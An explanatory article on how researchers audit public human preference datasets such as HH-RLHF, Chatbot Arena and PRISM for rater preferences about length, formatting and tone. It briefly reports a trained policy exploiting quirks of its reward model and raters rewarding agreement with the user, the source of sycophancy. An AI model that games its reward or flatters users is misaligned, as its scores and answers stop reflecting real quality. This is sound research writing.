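# What audits of public human preference datasets have found about length, formatting and style

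## What a preference dataset records and what an audit looks for

A preference dataset contains prompts, each with two or more responses and a label showing which response a rater preferred. Developers use this data to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model can answer the same question in many ways, and people like some answers much better than others.

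Several large preference datasets are public, and researchers audit them by checking which properties of a response predict the rater's choice. Some are properties the raters were told to judge, such as helpfulness. Others are surface features of the writing, such as length, lists, bold text or tone. A model trained on the labels can learn either kind.

### From choices to a trained model

The usual way to train on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first show people two responses to a prompt and record which one they pick. They then fit a reward model, which gives each response a score, so that the responses people picked tend to score higher. Finally, they train the language model, called the policy, to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Developers collect comparisons because people often find it much easier to compare two answers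 than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

The reward model normally rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If response A has the score r(A) and response B the score r(B), the probability that a rater picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of about 73%, and so do scores of 102 and 101, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the formula gives high probability to the choices that raters made.

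Liu and colleagues show that in the simplest case, where the score is a weighted sum of a response's features, fitting it is a logistic regression (a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes) on the differences between the two responses. Suppose each word is worth 0.01 points. If two responses are otherwise equal but one is 100 words longer, the longer one scores one point higher, and the predicted chance that it wins is 73%. If longer responses do win at that rate in the data, and no other feature accounts for it, the regression will produce that weight whether or not anyone wanted to reward length.

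The last step needs a brake, because the reward model is only a stand-in for the raters and a policy can find responses that score well without being better. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. Its measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: take responses that the policy writes, and average the logarithm of how much more probable each has become than it was under the starting model. The policy then maximises

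reward model's score − λ × KL divergence

where λ sets the strength of the brake. It can be very weak. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how the AI company Anthropic trained early assistants with λ at 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty cost the policy less than 0.1 points, and they thought it might be wholly unnecessary. They also tested how far the scores could be trusted, by splitting their data in half, fitting a reward model to each half and training a policy against one of the two. The two models agreed on the policy's progress up to about 150,000 training samples. After that the model in use gave higher scores than the other one, a sign that the policy was exploiting quirks of the model it trained against.

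Newer methods such as direct preference optimisation skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the pairs, but they still learn from the same labels.

### What one label leaves out

A pair of responses that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public dataset, shows how little information a preference label contains. A participant asked whether the model knew who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 replied that as of its last update the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and it is good to check the latest sources. The participant preferred GPT-4's response.

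The participant most likely chose GPT-4's response because it was right. PRISM's participants talked to the models in late 2023, and Zuma had left office in 2018. But the chosen response is also longer (33 words to the other's two), is written in full sentences, and includes a caveat about the model's knowledge and some advice. Any of these could have swayed the participant, and the label doesn't record which did. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) describes this as compression: a judgment about helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity is reduced to one signal, and a model trained on it may learn to favour long or polite responses instead of good ones.

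A reward model can predict which response an annotator chose, but Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) observe in *Inverse Constitutional AI* that neither a black-box reward model nor summary statistics can explain why that response won. Reading the pairs by hand is usually infeasible because they are too numerous and too long. An audit can instead use the size of the dataset to help separate the possible reasons. If the chosen response is both correct and longer, that pair alone does not show which quality decided the choice, but many thousands of pairs will include some in which the longer response is wrong.

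### The public datasets

The datasets that audits use most differ in who chose, what the instructions were and where the responses came from.

| Dataset | Kind of label | Who chose | Instruction | Source of the responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpful part | Paid judgment | US crowdworkers | Pick the more helpful and honest response | Anthropic's own models |
| HH-RLHF, harmless part | Paid judgment | US crowdworkers | Provoke the model, then pick the more harmful response | Anthropic's own models |
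| Chatbot Arena | **Vote** | Unpaid visitors to a website | Pick the better response; no criteria | Two anonymous models that the site draws |
| PRISM | Paid judgment | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | Rate each response from "Terrible" to "Perfect"; no criteria | 21 models, told to stay within 50 words |
| Community Alignment | Paid judgment | 3,603 people in five countries | Pick the best of four | Mostly one model, prompted for diversity |
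| Stanford Human Preferences | **Vote** | Reddit readers | None | Comments by Reddit users |
| WebGPT comparisons | Paid judgment | Contractors for OpenAI | Pick the more useful answer overall | A model that searches the web |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Human judgment **with AI** | A team of more than 28 annotators | Judge helpfulness and harmlessness, separately and combined | Small Llama models |

HH-RLHF ("HH" means "helpful and harmless") is the oldest large set of chatbot conversations covered here. Bai and colleagues report that at one stage roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data. They did not screen workers for label quality, and the workers' choices later matched those of Anthropic's own researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A pattern in this dataset may therefore reflect the tastes of a few dozen people, with a good deal of noise.

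In the harmless part, workers tried to get the model to misbehave and picked the more harmful of two responses. The conversation then continued from that response. For training, Bai and colleagues count the picked response as the worse one. They came to regret this design because, beyond the first turn, the data contain examples of what to avoid but hardly any sophisticated replies to harmful requests.

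Chatbot Arena, by contrast, collects votes from a huge, anonymous crowd. It began in 2023 as a project of LMSYS, a group with roots in several universities, and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. It had gathered over 3 million votes by 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). A visitor types any prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models side by side, and then picks one, declares a tie or marks both as bad. The site names the models only after the vote, so their reputations can't influence it, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked only for comparisons because so many different users could hardly follow one grading rubric. The votes are meant for ranking models, again with the Bradley–Terry formula, but with one score per model instead of one per response.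 Developers also train on the votes, although visitors were not asked to produce training data.

Reddit votes reflect a rater's judgment even less directly. Voters don't have to compare a comment with a particular alternative; researchers build the pairs afterwards from the vote counts. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025), an audit of seven datasets, keeps a pair only if the winning comment has at least 10 upvotes and at least twice as many as the loser. Upvotes can also reflect different reasons for liking a comment. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the instructions for an AI judge of these pairs include a reminder that readers also upvote what is interesting or entertaining.

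Some widely used preference datasets contain no human choices. GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback and Nectar, which Chiang and colleagues class as synthetic approximations of human preferences, so an audit of those two would describe GPT-4's leanings. PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, combines human and AI judgments. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) report that having annotators work jointly with an AI made the labels more consistent. Language models also wrote more than three quarters of the prompts.

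PRISM and Community Alignment come closest to a designed survey. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) recorded participants' backgrounds, gave them sliders without visible numbers and deliberately offered no guidelines on what makes a response good. After each conversation, it also asked them how much qualities such as good writing had mattered to their choice. In Community Alignment, presented in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), raters explained 44% of the 233,319 comparisons in their own words. Two thirds of all the comparisons are in languages other than English, and Movva and colleagues drop non-English prompts, so their results for this dataset describe only its English comparisons.

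### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues break the making of a dataset into three draws:

Pr(prompt) × Pr(two responses, given the prompt) × Pr(label, given the prompt and the responses)

Each record in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two responses to it, and a rater's label for which response is better. The rater's taste affects only the label, because the prompt and responses have already fixed what there is to choose between. Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure, which depend on how its responses differ, from the preferences its raters express. Talk of "what people prefer" tends to conflate the two.

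A *measurable preference* is a feature on which the two responses in a pair differ often enough for the dataset to show whether raters favor it. Measurable preferences depend only on the prompts and responses, so one can list them before any rater sees the data. An *expressed preference* is a feature that predicts which response the raters chose. If every pair consists of two formal responses, the labels can't show that raters would prefer informal ones. Zhang and colleagues compare this to offering an apple or a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit.

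To isolate the effect of the responses, they also had GPT-4o label responses to PRISM's prompts by a fixed rule, such as always preferring the one closer to traditional values (religion, family, deference to authority), and then trained models on the result. Training on PRISM's original responses, which 21 models had written independently, made little difference. The trained models won about half the time against their untrained versions on the value in question. Win rates rose to around 70–90% when a single model wrote the responses four at a time and was told to make them represent diverse values. The labelling rule was the same in both runs, but the independently written responses lacked variety. Four responses sampled independently from one model included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average, compared with 60% when the prompt asked for diversity. GPT-4o both labelled the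 data and scored the outcome, so the experiment is not evidence about human taste, but it does show that labels cannot convey a preference when the responses vary too little to express it.

The real datasets show the same dependence. PRISM and Community Alignment both told raters to start conversations about their values, yet Movva and colleagues find that PRISM's pairs differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages at all, while Community Alignment's differ in topic and in the values they convey. They attribute this to sampling, because PRISM's responses came from many models answering independently and Community Alignment's came from one model prompted for diversity. PRISM's word limit is an even clearer example, since Kirk and colleagues imposed it partly to keep length from distorting the ratings. If an audit finds little preference for length in PRISM, the limit is a better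 explanation than participants not caring about length.

An expressed preference is a correlation. In the South African pair, GPT-4 wrote the longer response, which was also the correct one, and stronger models may well tend to write longer responses and to be correct more often. Length would then predict the choice even if raters cared only about the facts. Model strength would be a confounder here, a third factor that affects both the feature and the label. Audits try to hold the obvious confounders constant. Movva and colleagues concede that they cannot be sure any feature they find *causes* the choice, but add that a model can learn it from the labels regardless.

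### When a preference counts as hidden

A hidden preference is a pattern in the labels that is neither requested in the rating instructions nor mentioned in the dataset's documentation. Raters may still know that they have the preference, such as a liking for bullet points, and it may be a reasonable one.

Whether a preference is hidden depends on the instructions given to raters as much as on the labels. Chatbot Arena and PRISM gave no criteria, so nearly every regularity in their labels is one that nobody requested. For HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues write in their main text that they largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" means, but their appendix reproduces a page of quite specific advanced instructions that the task linked to. Under these instructions, the assistant should always be polite and friendly, recognise when someone just wants a concise answer, ask for more information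 only where relevant, and be appropriately humble about what it does not know.

Anthropic thus asked for the politeness preference in HH-RLHF. Movva and colleagues report that raters disliked clarifying questions and responses that express uncertainty. Anthropic's instructions partly explain the dislike of clarifying questions, but not the dislike of uncertainty, since on the same page Anthropic told workers to value humility.

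## Audits that test features chosen in advance

To test whether raters favour a feature such as length, an auditor can measure it in both responses of every pair, subtract one value from the other, and check whether the difference predicts which response the rater chose. Subtracting removes much of what the two responses share, including effects of the prompt. For example, a question about tax law may draw longer answers than a greeting does, but both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the difference in their lengths does not simply reflect the topic.

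These audits can only find preferences that researchers thought to look for. Their methods range from calculating a single percentage to fitting a regression with thousands of terms, and the more complex methods are used mostly to control for confounders.

### Two ways to measure a feature

A short program can count words, list lines, bold passages, exclamation marks and stock refusal phrases. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) measured twelve features of the responses in PRISM, most of them by counting. They measured length as the logarithm of the word count, so going from 20 to 40 words raises the measure as much as going from 200 to 400. They used log(1 + count) for list lines and refusal phrases, so the first list line raises the measure more than the tenth.

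Counts are easy to make and repeat, but they may miss the quality they are meant to measure. Chen and colleagues counted numbers and capitalised words per 100 words as a sign that a response was factual and informative. PRISM's participants had also rated how factual and informative their chosen responses seemed. Those ratings were almost unrelated to the count and more closely related to length.

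Detectors can also flag the wrong things. Oprea and Bâra's refusal detector probably flagged many ordinary answers in HH-RLHF. It counted 72–73% of both the chosen and the rejected responses as refusals, and an assistant that refused that often would have been of little use to the crowdworkers. Oprea and Bâra concluded from the similar rates that refusing makes little difference to preference, but if the detector mislabeled many answers, the rates are weak evidence about refusals.

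No program can count politeness or empathy reliably, so auditors ask a language model to judge them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, did this for 15,000 pairs from the helpful part of HH-RLHF. They showed GPT-4 the conversation and both responses, then asked a question such as which response is more polite or which agrees better with the user's stated beliefs. They reminded GPT-4 that the two might be equally polite, and gave it a third option for that case. They scored each answer +1 if response A has more of the attribute, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are similar. Claude 2 suggested the attributes, and the researchers merged those that overlapped. This left 24 questions, but the results list 23 features because they combine two questions about agreeing with the user.

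A model can also score each response separately. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) puts every feature on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, before taking the difference between the two responses. Scoring responses separately also allows a model to rate a response that isn't paired with another. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025), three models score responses on 12 attributes, and the researchers average the scores to reduce the effect of any one model's quirks.

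Labelling models make mistakes, and random mistakes are less of a problem than systematic ones. If GPT-4 sometimes picks the wrong response at random, the feature will look less influential than it is, but a large dataset can still reveal the effect. Sharma and colleagues rely on this when they argue that a few errors are not a significant issue. More data won't help if the errors consistently favour one kind of response. For example, if GPT-4 tends to call the longer response more informative, whatever it contains, a preference for length would look like a preference for information. The researchers checked labels by hand and got qualitatively similar results with Claude 2 as the labeller, which makes a bias specific to GPT-4 less likely, though the two models could share a bias.

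### Win rates and averages

The simplest test is the length heuristic, which predicts that the rater preferred the longer response. If length were unrelated to the labels, it would be right half the time. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that it is right for 55.7% of the WebGPT comparisons. The heuristic needs no training and has no settings to adjust, but it treats a response that is one word longer the same as one that is 200 words longer.

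Average lengths take the size of the gap into account. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that in about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, the chosen responses average 192 words and the rejected ones 160. In HH-RLHF, Oprea and Bâra find an average gap of less than three words. Averages can also mislead, because a few very long chosen responses can raise the average even in a dataset where the longer response usually loses.

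For a feature that a response either has or lacks, such as a list, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues compare the share of chosen responses that have it with the share of rejected ones. Pairs in which both responses have a list add equally to the two shares and so dilute the difference. A more direct measure is how often the response with a list wins when the other has none, although responses with lists usually have other features that could also affect the result.

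### A worked example with lists and length

In this invented example, a dataset has 1,000 pairs in which exactly one response contains a list, and the two responses always differ in length.

| The response with the list is | Pairs | Wins for the list | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| the longer one | 700 | 455 | 65% |
| the shorter one | 300 | 135 | 45% |
| either | 1,000 | 590 | 59% |

Responses with a list have a raw win rate of 59%, 9 points above an even chance. But they are also the longer response in 70% of the pairs, so some of their wins may be due to length.

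To separate the effect of lists from that of length, suppose that a list adds *x* points to a response's chance of winning, being longer adds *y*, and being shorter subtracts *y*. Then 50 + *x* + *y* = 65 and 50 + *x* − *y* = 45, which gives *x* = 5 and *y* = 10. Averaging the two win rates with equal weight is a quicker way to get the same answer: (65 + 45) / 2 = 55, or 5 points above 50. The win-rate change for lists, with length held constant, is therefore 5 points. The other 4 points of the raw figure come from length, because the response with the list was longer in 700 pairs and shorter in only 300.

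The length heuristic overestimates the effect of length on the same data for the same reason. The longer response wins 455 + 165 = 620 times, or 62%, so length appears to add 12 percentage points instead of 10.

The calculation assumes that a list helps a long response as much as a short one. The two win rates are not enough to check this, because they would be the same if a list added 15 points for longer responses and subtracted 5 for shorter ones, and length had no effect. Pairs in which neither response has a list would help test the assumption. If it holds, the longer response should win about 60% of them.

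Singhal and colleagues test trained models by sorting responses into length groups 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) wide and comparing rewards only within each group. Grouping works well for one or two features, but with more features, too few pairs remain in each group. Sharma and colleagues had 15,000 pairs and 23 features, each of which could be +1, 0 or −1. That allows about 94 billion combinations, so they needed a regression, which estimates one weight per feature from all the pairs at once.

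### The regression on HH-RLHF

Sharma and colleagues model the probability that a rater prefers response A as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + αₙφₙ))

Each φ is GPT-4's answer for one feature (+1, 0 or −1), and each α is that feature's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula for a score that is a weighted sum of features. If A is more polite than B and they are equal on everything else, the sum is the weight for politeness. A weight of 0 then gives A a 50% chance of being preferred, and a weight of 0.2 gives it 55%. Fitting this regression to the invented pairs above gives weights of about 0.21 for lists and about 0.41 for length, which convert back to win rates of 55% and 60%.

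The regression is Bayesian, meaning that it starts from a stated belief about the weights, called a prior, and updates it with the data. Here the prior for every weight is a Laplace distribution, a sharp peak with equal tails on either side:

p(α) = e^(−|α| / b) / 2b, with b = 0.01

The peak is at zero, so before any labels are used, the model gives each feature equal odds of helping or hurting. The value of b sets the typical size of a weight at this stage. At 0.01, a typical weight would move an even chance by only a quarter of a percentage point. A feature therefore needs support from many pairs to get a noticeable weight, which makes the audit less likely to mistake noise for a pattern. The researchers chose this value because it gave the best predictions on held-out pairs. The output is a range of plausible values for each weight, which they summarise with 6,000 random draws.

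Agreement with the user's views is among the largest effects, which change the chance of winning by about 6 percentage points. An effect of that size needs a weight of about 0.24, or 24 times the scale of the prior, so the data clearly outweighed the initial assumption that effects would be small.

The regression, which has only two dozen weights, picked the rater's choice in 71.3% of held-out pairs. A preference model (also called a reward model) with 52 billion parameters, which Anthropic trained on the same data and which uses the full text, reaches about 72%. The held-out set had only 1,000 pairs, so the regression's figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the difference between the two is too small to distinguish from sampling error.

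The regression's predictive accuracy is weaker evidence for the individual weights. Several of the questions ask GPT-4 which response is more relevant, more truthful, better written or more logically sound, which is close to asking which response is better. A regression on these answers could predict the raters' preferences well simply because GPT-4's overall judgment resembles theirs, even if it assigns the wrong weights to individual features.

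None of the features is a word count. The nearest are conciseness, which the prompt defines as using fewer unnecessary words and staying on topic, and rigour, which covers thorough and exhaustive responses. Sharma and colleagues describe effects as holding "all else equal", but their analysis does not hold length constant. If raters like long responses and GPT-4 rates long responses as rigorous, the estimated effect of rigour will include some of the effect of length.

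The researchers ran two checks on how stable the weights are. They first refitted the model six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and the pattern held. They then refitted it with one feature removed at a time to imitate a hidden confounder. If removing truthfulness greatly changed the weight for politeness, for example, an unmeasured feature of the same kind could already be distorting the results. The weights changed somewhat but the ranking broadly held, although in some versions an authoritative tone replaced agreement as the strongest predictor. This check only tests the effect of removing features the researchers had measured, so it cannot show how adding length would change the weights.

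### The regression on PRISM

The regression by Chen and colleagues deals with a confounder that the HH-RLHF analysis leaves alone, namely which model wrote the response. PRISM suits this purpose because up to four different models answered each opening prompt and the participant rated every answer on a scale from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues use 29,347 of these ratings, from 7,978 conversations with 1,396 people. They drop responses of fewer than three words, so a reply as short as "Jacob Zuma" would not count. Their formula is

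rating = conversation + model + position + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₂x₁₂ + error

The first three terms are fixed effects, each of which removes one possible confounder. The regression estimates a separate constant for every conversation, each of the 21 models and each position on the screen.

- The conversation constant absorbs whatever affects all the answers to one prompt alike. Some people rate generously and some prompts are easy, and neither can now pass for an effect of length.
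- The model constant absorbs each model's average quality, so the general advantage of a strong model that writes long answers no longer counts in favour of length.
- The position constant absorbs any habit of rating, say, the first answer on the screen higher.

The remaining terms are the twelve features. Chen and colleagues measure each feature relative to the other answers in the same conversation and divide by its standard deviation, or typical spread. A coefficient of 2 for lists would mean that an answer with one standard deviation more list lines gets 2 more rating points, with the other features, the model and the position held constant. Length has the largest coefficient. The researchers also account for the dependence between ratings by the same person, since ignoring it would make the results look more certain than they are.

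Ratings hold more information than choices because they show whether the preferred response won by 2 points or by 50. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses both, with one set of regressions for which response scored highest and another for the scores themselves.

Model identity and position alone account for 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations, and adding all twelve features raises this only to 25.6%. An audit that ignores which model wrote each response can easily attribute part of that 19.5% to a surface feature.

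A model constant removes only the average, however. The same model may write a long, good answer on one topic and a short, poor one on another, so length and quality would still rise together. Chen and colleagues have a partial check, because in later turns of a conversation participants rated two answers from the same model. Weights from the first turn predicted the preferred answer in 54.8% of 17,908 such pairs. The coefficient for length was still positive, but only about a third as large as in the first turn. Some of the first-turn association may therefore have reflected differences between models that the constants missed, although people may also rate two answers from one model more alike. Even in these pairs, the longer answer could be the better one.

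The researchers also wrote down their features and main tests before running the analysis, without registering the plan publicly. Choosing features in advance helps because someone who tries dozens and reports only those that worked will include a few that worked by luck.

### Correlated features and edited pairs

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an estimate can change as controls are added. It audits votes from a site, also called DSArena, where people upload data, receive analyses from two anonymous models and vote for one. The analyses are full reports averaging about 3,200 words. In 2,038 votes, the report with more words won 68.3% of the time. In a regression with a constant for each of the 12 models, being one standard deviation longer than its rival multiplied a report's odds of winning by 1.28, which would raise an even chance to 56%.

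Next they added eight other features, including the number of pages, tables and figures and how long the model had worked. The odds ratio for words fell to 0.81, where a value below 1 means that people prefer shorter reports. Its 95% interval widened from 1.11 to 1.52 before the change to 0.52 to 1.26 after it, so the votes are compatible with words helping, hurting or making no difference. The estimate became less certain because long reports tend to have more pages and tables, which leaves few pairs that differ in word count but are otherwise the same.

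Adding controls changes what an estimate means, so more controls are not always better. Suppose people like long reports because they have room for more tables. If the number of tables is held constant, length will seem to have no effect. That is correct for the words alone, but a model that cut its reports in half could still lose votes because it would have less room for tables. Likewise, if longer answers in HH-RLHF win because they contain more information, controlling for informativeness hides part of why length helps.

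None of these methods can show that a feature caused a choice, because the auditor never sees the same response with and without it. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues made that comparison by taking responses that contained a pattern, such as bold text or a list, and removing it. This gave them 200 pairs per pattern, with the two versions in each pair otherwise identical. A judge with no preference for the pattern should choose the version with it about half the time. If a judge chooses it much more often, the reason can't be accuracy or the model that wrote the response, since both are the same in the two versions.

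However, the people who labelled HH-RLHF or voted on Chatbot Arena never saw the edited pairs, so these need new judgments. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues got theirs from GPT-4 and several reward models, which showed strong biases of their own, rather than from human raters. Some features are also hard to edit in isolation. Removing the asterisks around a bold word changes only the formatting, but cutting 100 words from an answer removes either information or padding, and raters may judge those two cuts differently.

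## Audits that discover the features from the data

Raters in Community Alignment tend to reject responses that bring up environmental sustainability. This is one of the strongest patterns in the dataset, but a researcher drawing up a list of features to test would be unlikely to include it. The list would contain length, politeness and bullet points, because earlier studies found that those matter. An audit limited to that list would leave the effects of other features unexplained, or attribute them to listed features that often occur alongside them.

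Some audits therefore find features in the data and then test them. Movva and colleagues found the sustainability pattern this way, along with features as specific as whether a chatbot claims it can generate images.

### From pairs of responses to 32 features

Movva and colleagues first use a small OpenAI model to turn each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. They then subtract response B's embedding from response A's. The resulting list represents how the two responses differ, but none of its numbers has a readable meaning by itself.

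To get readable features, they train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small network has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder computes 32 values, each a weighted sum of the 1,536 numbers, and sets all but the strongest to zero. The decoder rebuilds the 1,536 numbers from the remaining values, and training adjusts both parts to make the rebuilt numbers as close as possible to the originals. Only about four of the 32 features are active in a typical pair, so a feature reduces the error most if it stands for a difference found in many pairs, such as one response using a list when the other doesn't.

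The network keeps an average of four active features per pair across a batch. In a batch of 100 pairs, it keeps the 400 strongest values, so two very different responses may have seven active features and two similar ones only one. Each value is positive if response A has more of the feature, negative if response B does, and zero if the pair doesn't differ on it. Many sparse autoencoders don't allow negative values, but with that design the network tended to learn the same feature twice, once for each response.

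Each dataset gets its own autoencoder with 32 features, far fewer than the tens of thousands in autoencoders that researchers use to study the inside of language models. Movva and colleagues tried up to 128 and found that the extra features didn't improve predictions of the raters' choices, and that more of them were redundant or hard to describe. The number is still a judgment call, because a short list leaves out real detail. For Community Alignment, 24 of the 32 features were distinct, compared with 72 when there were 128.

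None of this uses the raters' labels, so the features show measurable preferences. However, the autoencoder is more likely to pick up differences that change the embedding a lot, whether or not raters care about them. For example, replacing one name with another can make a correct answer false but barely change its embedding. Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. Their results therefore describe conversations where preferences can depend more on taste.

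### Putting the features into words

At this stage a feature is only a column of numbers. To describe it, Movva and colleagues take five pairs whose values are in the top 5% and ask GPT-5 which concept most clearly distinguishes the two responses. They repeat this with different pairs until they have five candidate descriptions.

The researchers then test how well each description fits its feature. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, reads the description and 300 held-out pairs in which the feature is active. It marks a pair +1 if the description applies more to response A, −1 if it applies more to B, and 0 if it applies to neither. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. The researchers keep the description with the highest fidelity of the five, and they discard the feature if that fidelity is not statistically significant after a correction for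 testing many features.

On average, 19.6 of the autoencoder's 32 features pass. The autoencoder helps, since simpler methods gave fewer usable features. Taking the 32 embedding numbers that vary most gave 12.7, and principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise many numbers with a few, gave 4.9.

The test is not hard to pass, however, because with 300 pairs and 32 features a correlation of about 0.18 is enough. The average fidelity is 0.33 out of a possible 1, so a description usually captures only part of what activates its feature. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions a starting point and recommend reading the pairs as well. For sustainability, reading the pairs changed the interpretation. One user had asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response suggested renting or buying second-hand to help the environment. About three quarters of the raters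 described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so they were probably objecting to an irrelevant answer rather than to environmentalism.

Three machine-learning researchers from outside the project also rated 47 of the most predictive features. The median rater found all 47 descriptions clear and 41 of them helpful for understanding what people prefer, but the raters did not check the descriptions against the data.

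The features also need to be stable across runs. Movva and colleagues repeated the analysis of HH-RLHF with another random seed and with another embedding model, and got broadly similar features both times. The comparison was lenient, because they matched each feature with its nearest counterpart, however distant. For example, they paired a feature about withholding instructions for harmful or rude acts with one about brief answers that lack detail.

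### From a feature to a win-rate change

The labels come in at the last step, a logistic regression for each feature:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βz + γℓ))

Here z is the feature's value for the pair and ℓ is the difference in word count between the two responses, both measured in standard deviations. The weight γ accounts for the effect of length, β is the effect of the feature with length held constant, and α is a constant.

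The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. In this formula, the logarithm of A's odds is α + βz + γℓ, so raising z by one standard deviation adds β to the log-odds and multiplies the odds by e^β. (Movva and colleagues mistakenly write that it multiplies the log-odds.) For sustainability in Community Alignment, β averages about −0.28 across raters, so a one-standard-deviation increase multiplies the odds by 0.76 and lowers an even chance of winning to 43%.

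The win-rate change for the same feature looks larger, at −34 points. One reason is that sustainability comes up in only 13% of pairs. The zeros in the other pairs make the standard deviation small, so a pair in which one response discusses sustainability is usually several standard deviations from zero.

The other reason is how Movva and colleagues define a win-rate change. They refit the regression on the pairs in which the feature is active, recording only which response has more of it. They then take response A's predicted chance of winning when it has more of the feature and subtract its chance when response B has more, holding the difference in length fixed. A change of −34 points means that, between responses of equal length, the one that says more about sustainability wins about 33% of the time and the other about 67%.

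In the invented example, a list raised a response's chance of being preferred from 50% to 55%, which was counted as 5 points. On this scale it would count as 10, the distance from 45% to 55%. Likewise, the largest effects that Sharma and colleagues found in HH-RLHF, about 6 points, would be about 12. Figures from the two audits are comparable only after this adjustment.

The regression controls only for length. It doesn't control for the other 31 features or for which model wrote each response, although the regression on PRISM did control for the model.

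Each dataset has its own features, so comparing datasets takes an extra step. Movva and colleagues pick features general enough to occur in several datasets. They have GPT-5 mini mark which response shows more of each feature in 10,000 random pairs per dataset, then run the same regression on those marks.

### Asking a language model for the reasons

Inverse Constitutional AI, the method that Findeis and colleagues introduced, uses a language model to propose features directly. Its name refers to constitutional AI, in which developers write down principles and a model uses them to judge responses. The inverse method starts from the judgments and looks for a short list of principles that would reproduce them. It has five steps:

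1. A language model sees one pair and the rater's choice, and proposes principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. An algorithm groups similar principles from different pairs into clusters.
3. It keeps one principle, drawn at random, from each cluster.
4. The language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, voting for one response or marking the principle as not relevant.
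5. The algorithm drops principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs or that don't help to predict the choices. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few.

Findeis and colleagues test the resulting list of principles, called a constitution, by giving it to a language model and measuring how often the model picks the same response as the rater. But a model such as GPT-4o already agrees with people on most pairs. On 65 test pairs from AlpacaEval, a dataset of human choices between responses to instructions, GPT-4o did about as well without the constitution as with it. High agreement on ordinary data is therefore weak evidence that the principles are right.

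The researchers avoided this problem by reversing every label, so that the worse response counted as preferred. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels. With a constitution derived from 65 other reversed pairs, it agreed with 66%. In a larger run, with 324 pairs for training and 324 for testing, agreement rose from 34% to 61%. The principles evidently contained information about the labels. But GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the principles GPT-4o had written, so the result also depended on which model applied them.

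Clifford, Amir and colleagues, including Findeis, measured that dependence in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026). They point out that a list of principles doesn't settle what to do when two of them conflict, for instance when one response is more concise and the other more thorough. If a language model makes the final choice, its own judgment settles the conflict. The alternative is a fixed rule, such as a majority vote with one vote per principle.

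Across three datasets and six sets of models, a language model given the constitution predicted 64.5% of held-out choices, and a majority vote over the same principles predicted 60.7%. The two methods picked the same response in only 73% of pairs. Different models also sometimes interpreted the same principle differently. When two models both considered a principle relevant to a pair, they agreed on which response it favoured 73% of the time, compared with about 81% for repeated runs of one model.

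Clifford and colleagues then discarded weak principles early and had a model rewrite middling ones using examples where those principles had failed. With the improved principles, the majority vote reached 64.6%, close to the language model's 65.5%. This is reassuring because anyone can follow a majority vote step by step. Still, a result of around 65% means the principles leave many individual choices unexplained.

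A plausible reason for a choice is also easy to find once the choice is known. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) asked GPT-4o to explain 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena. They grouped the 4,469 different reasons it gave into broader categories. The 21 categories that each occurred in at least 1% of the data cover over 89% of the reasons. The most common are clarity, thoroughness and accuracy.

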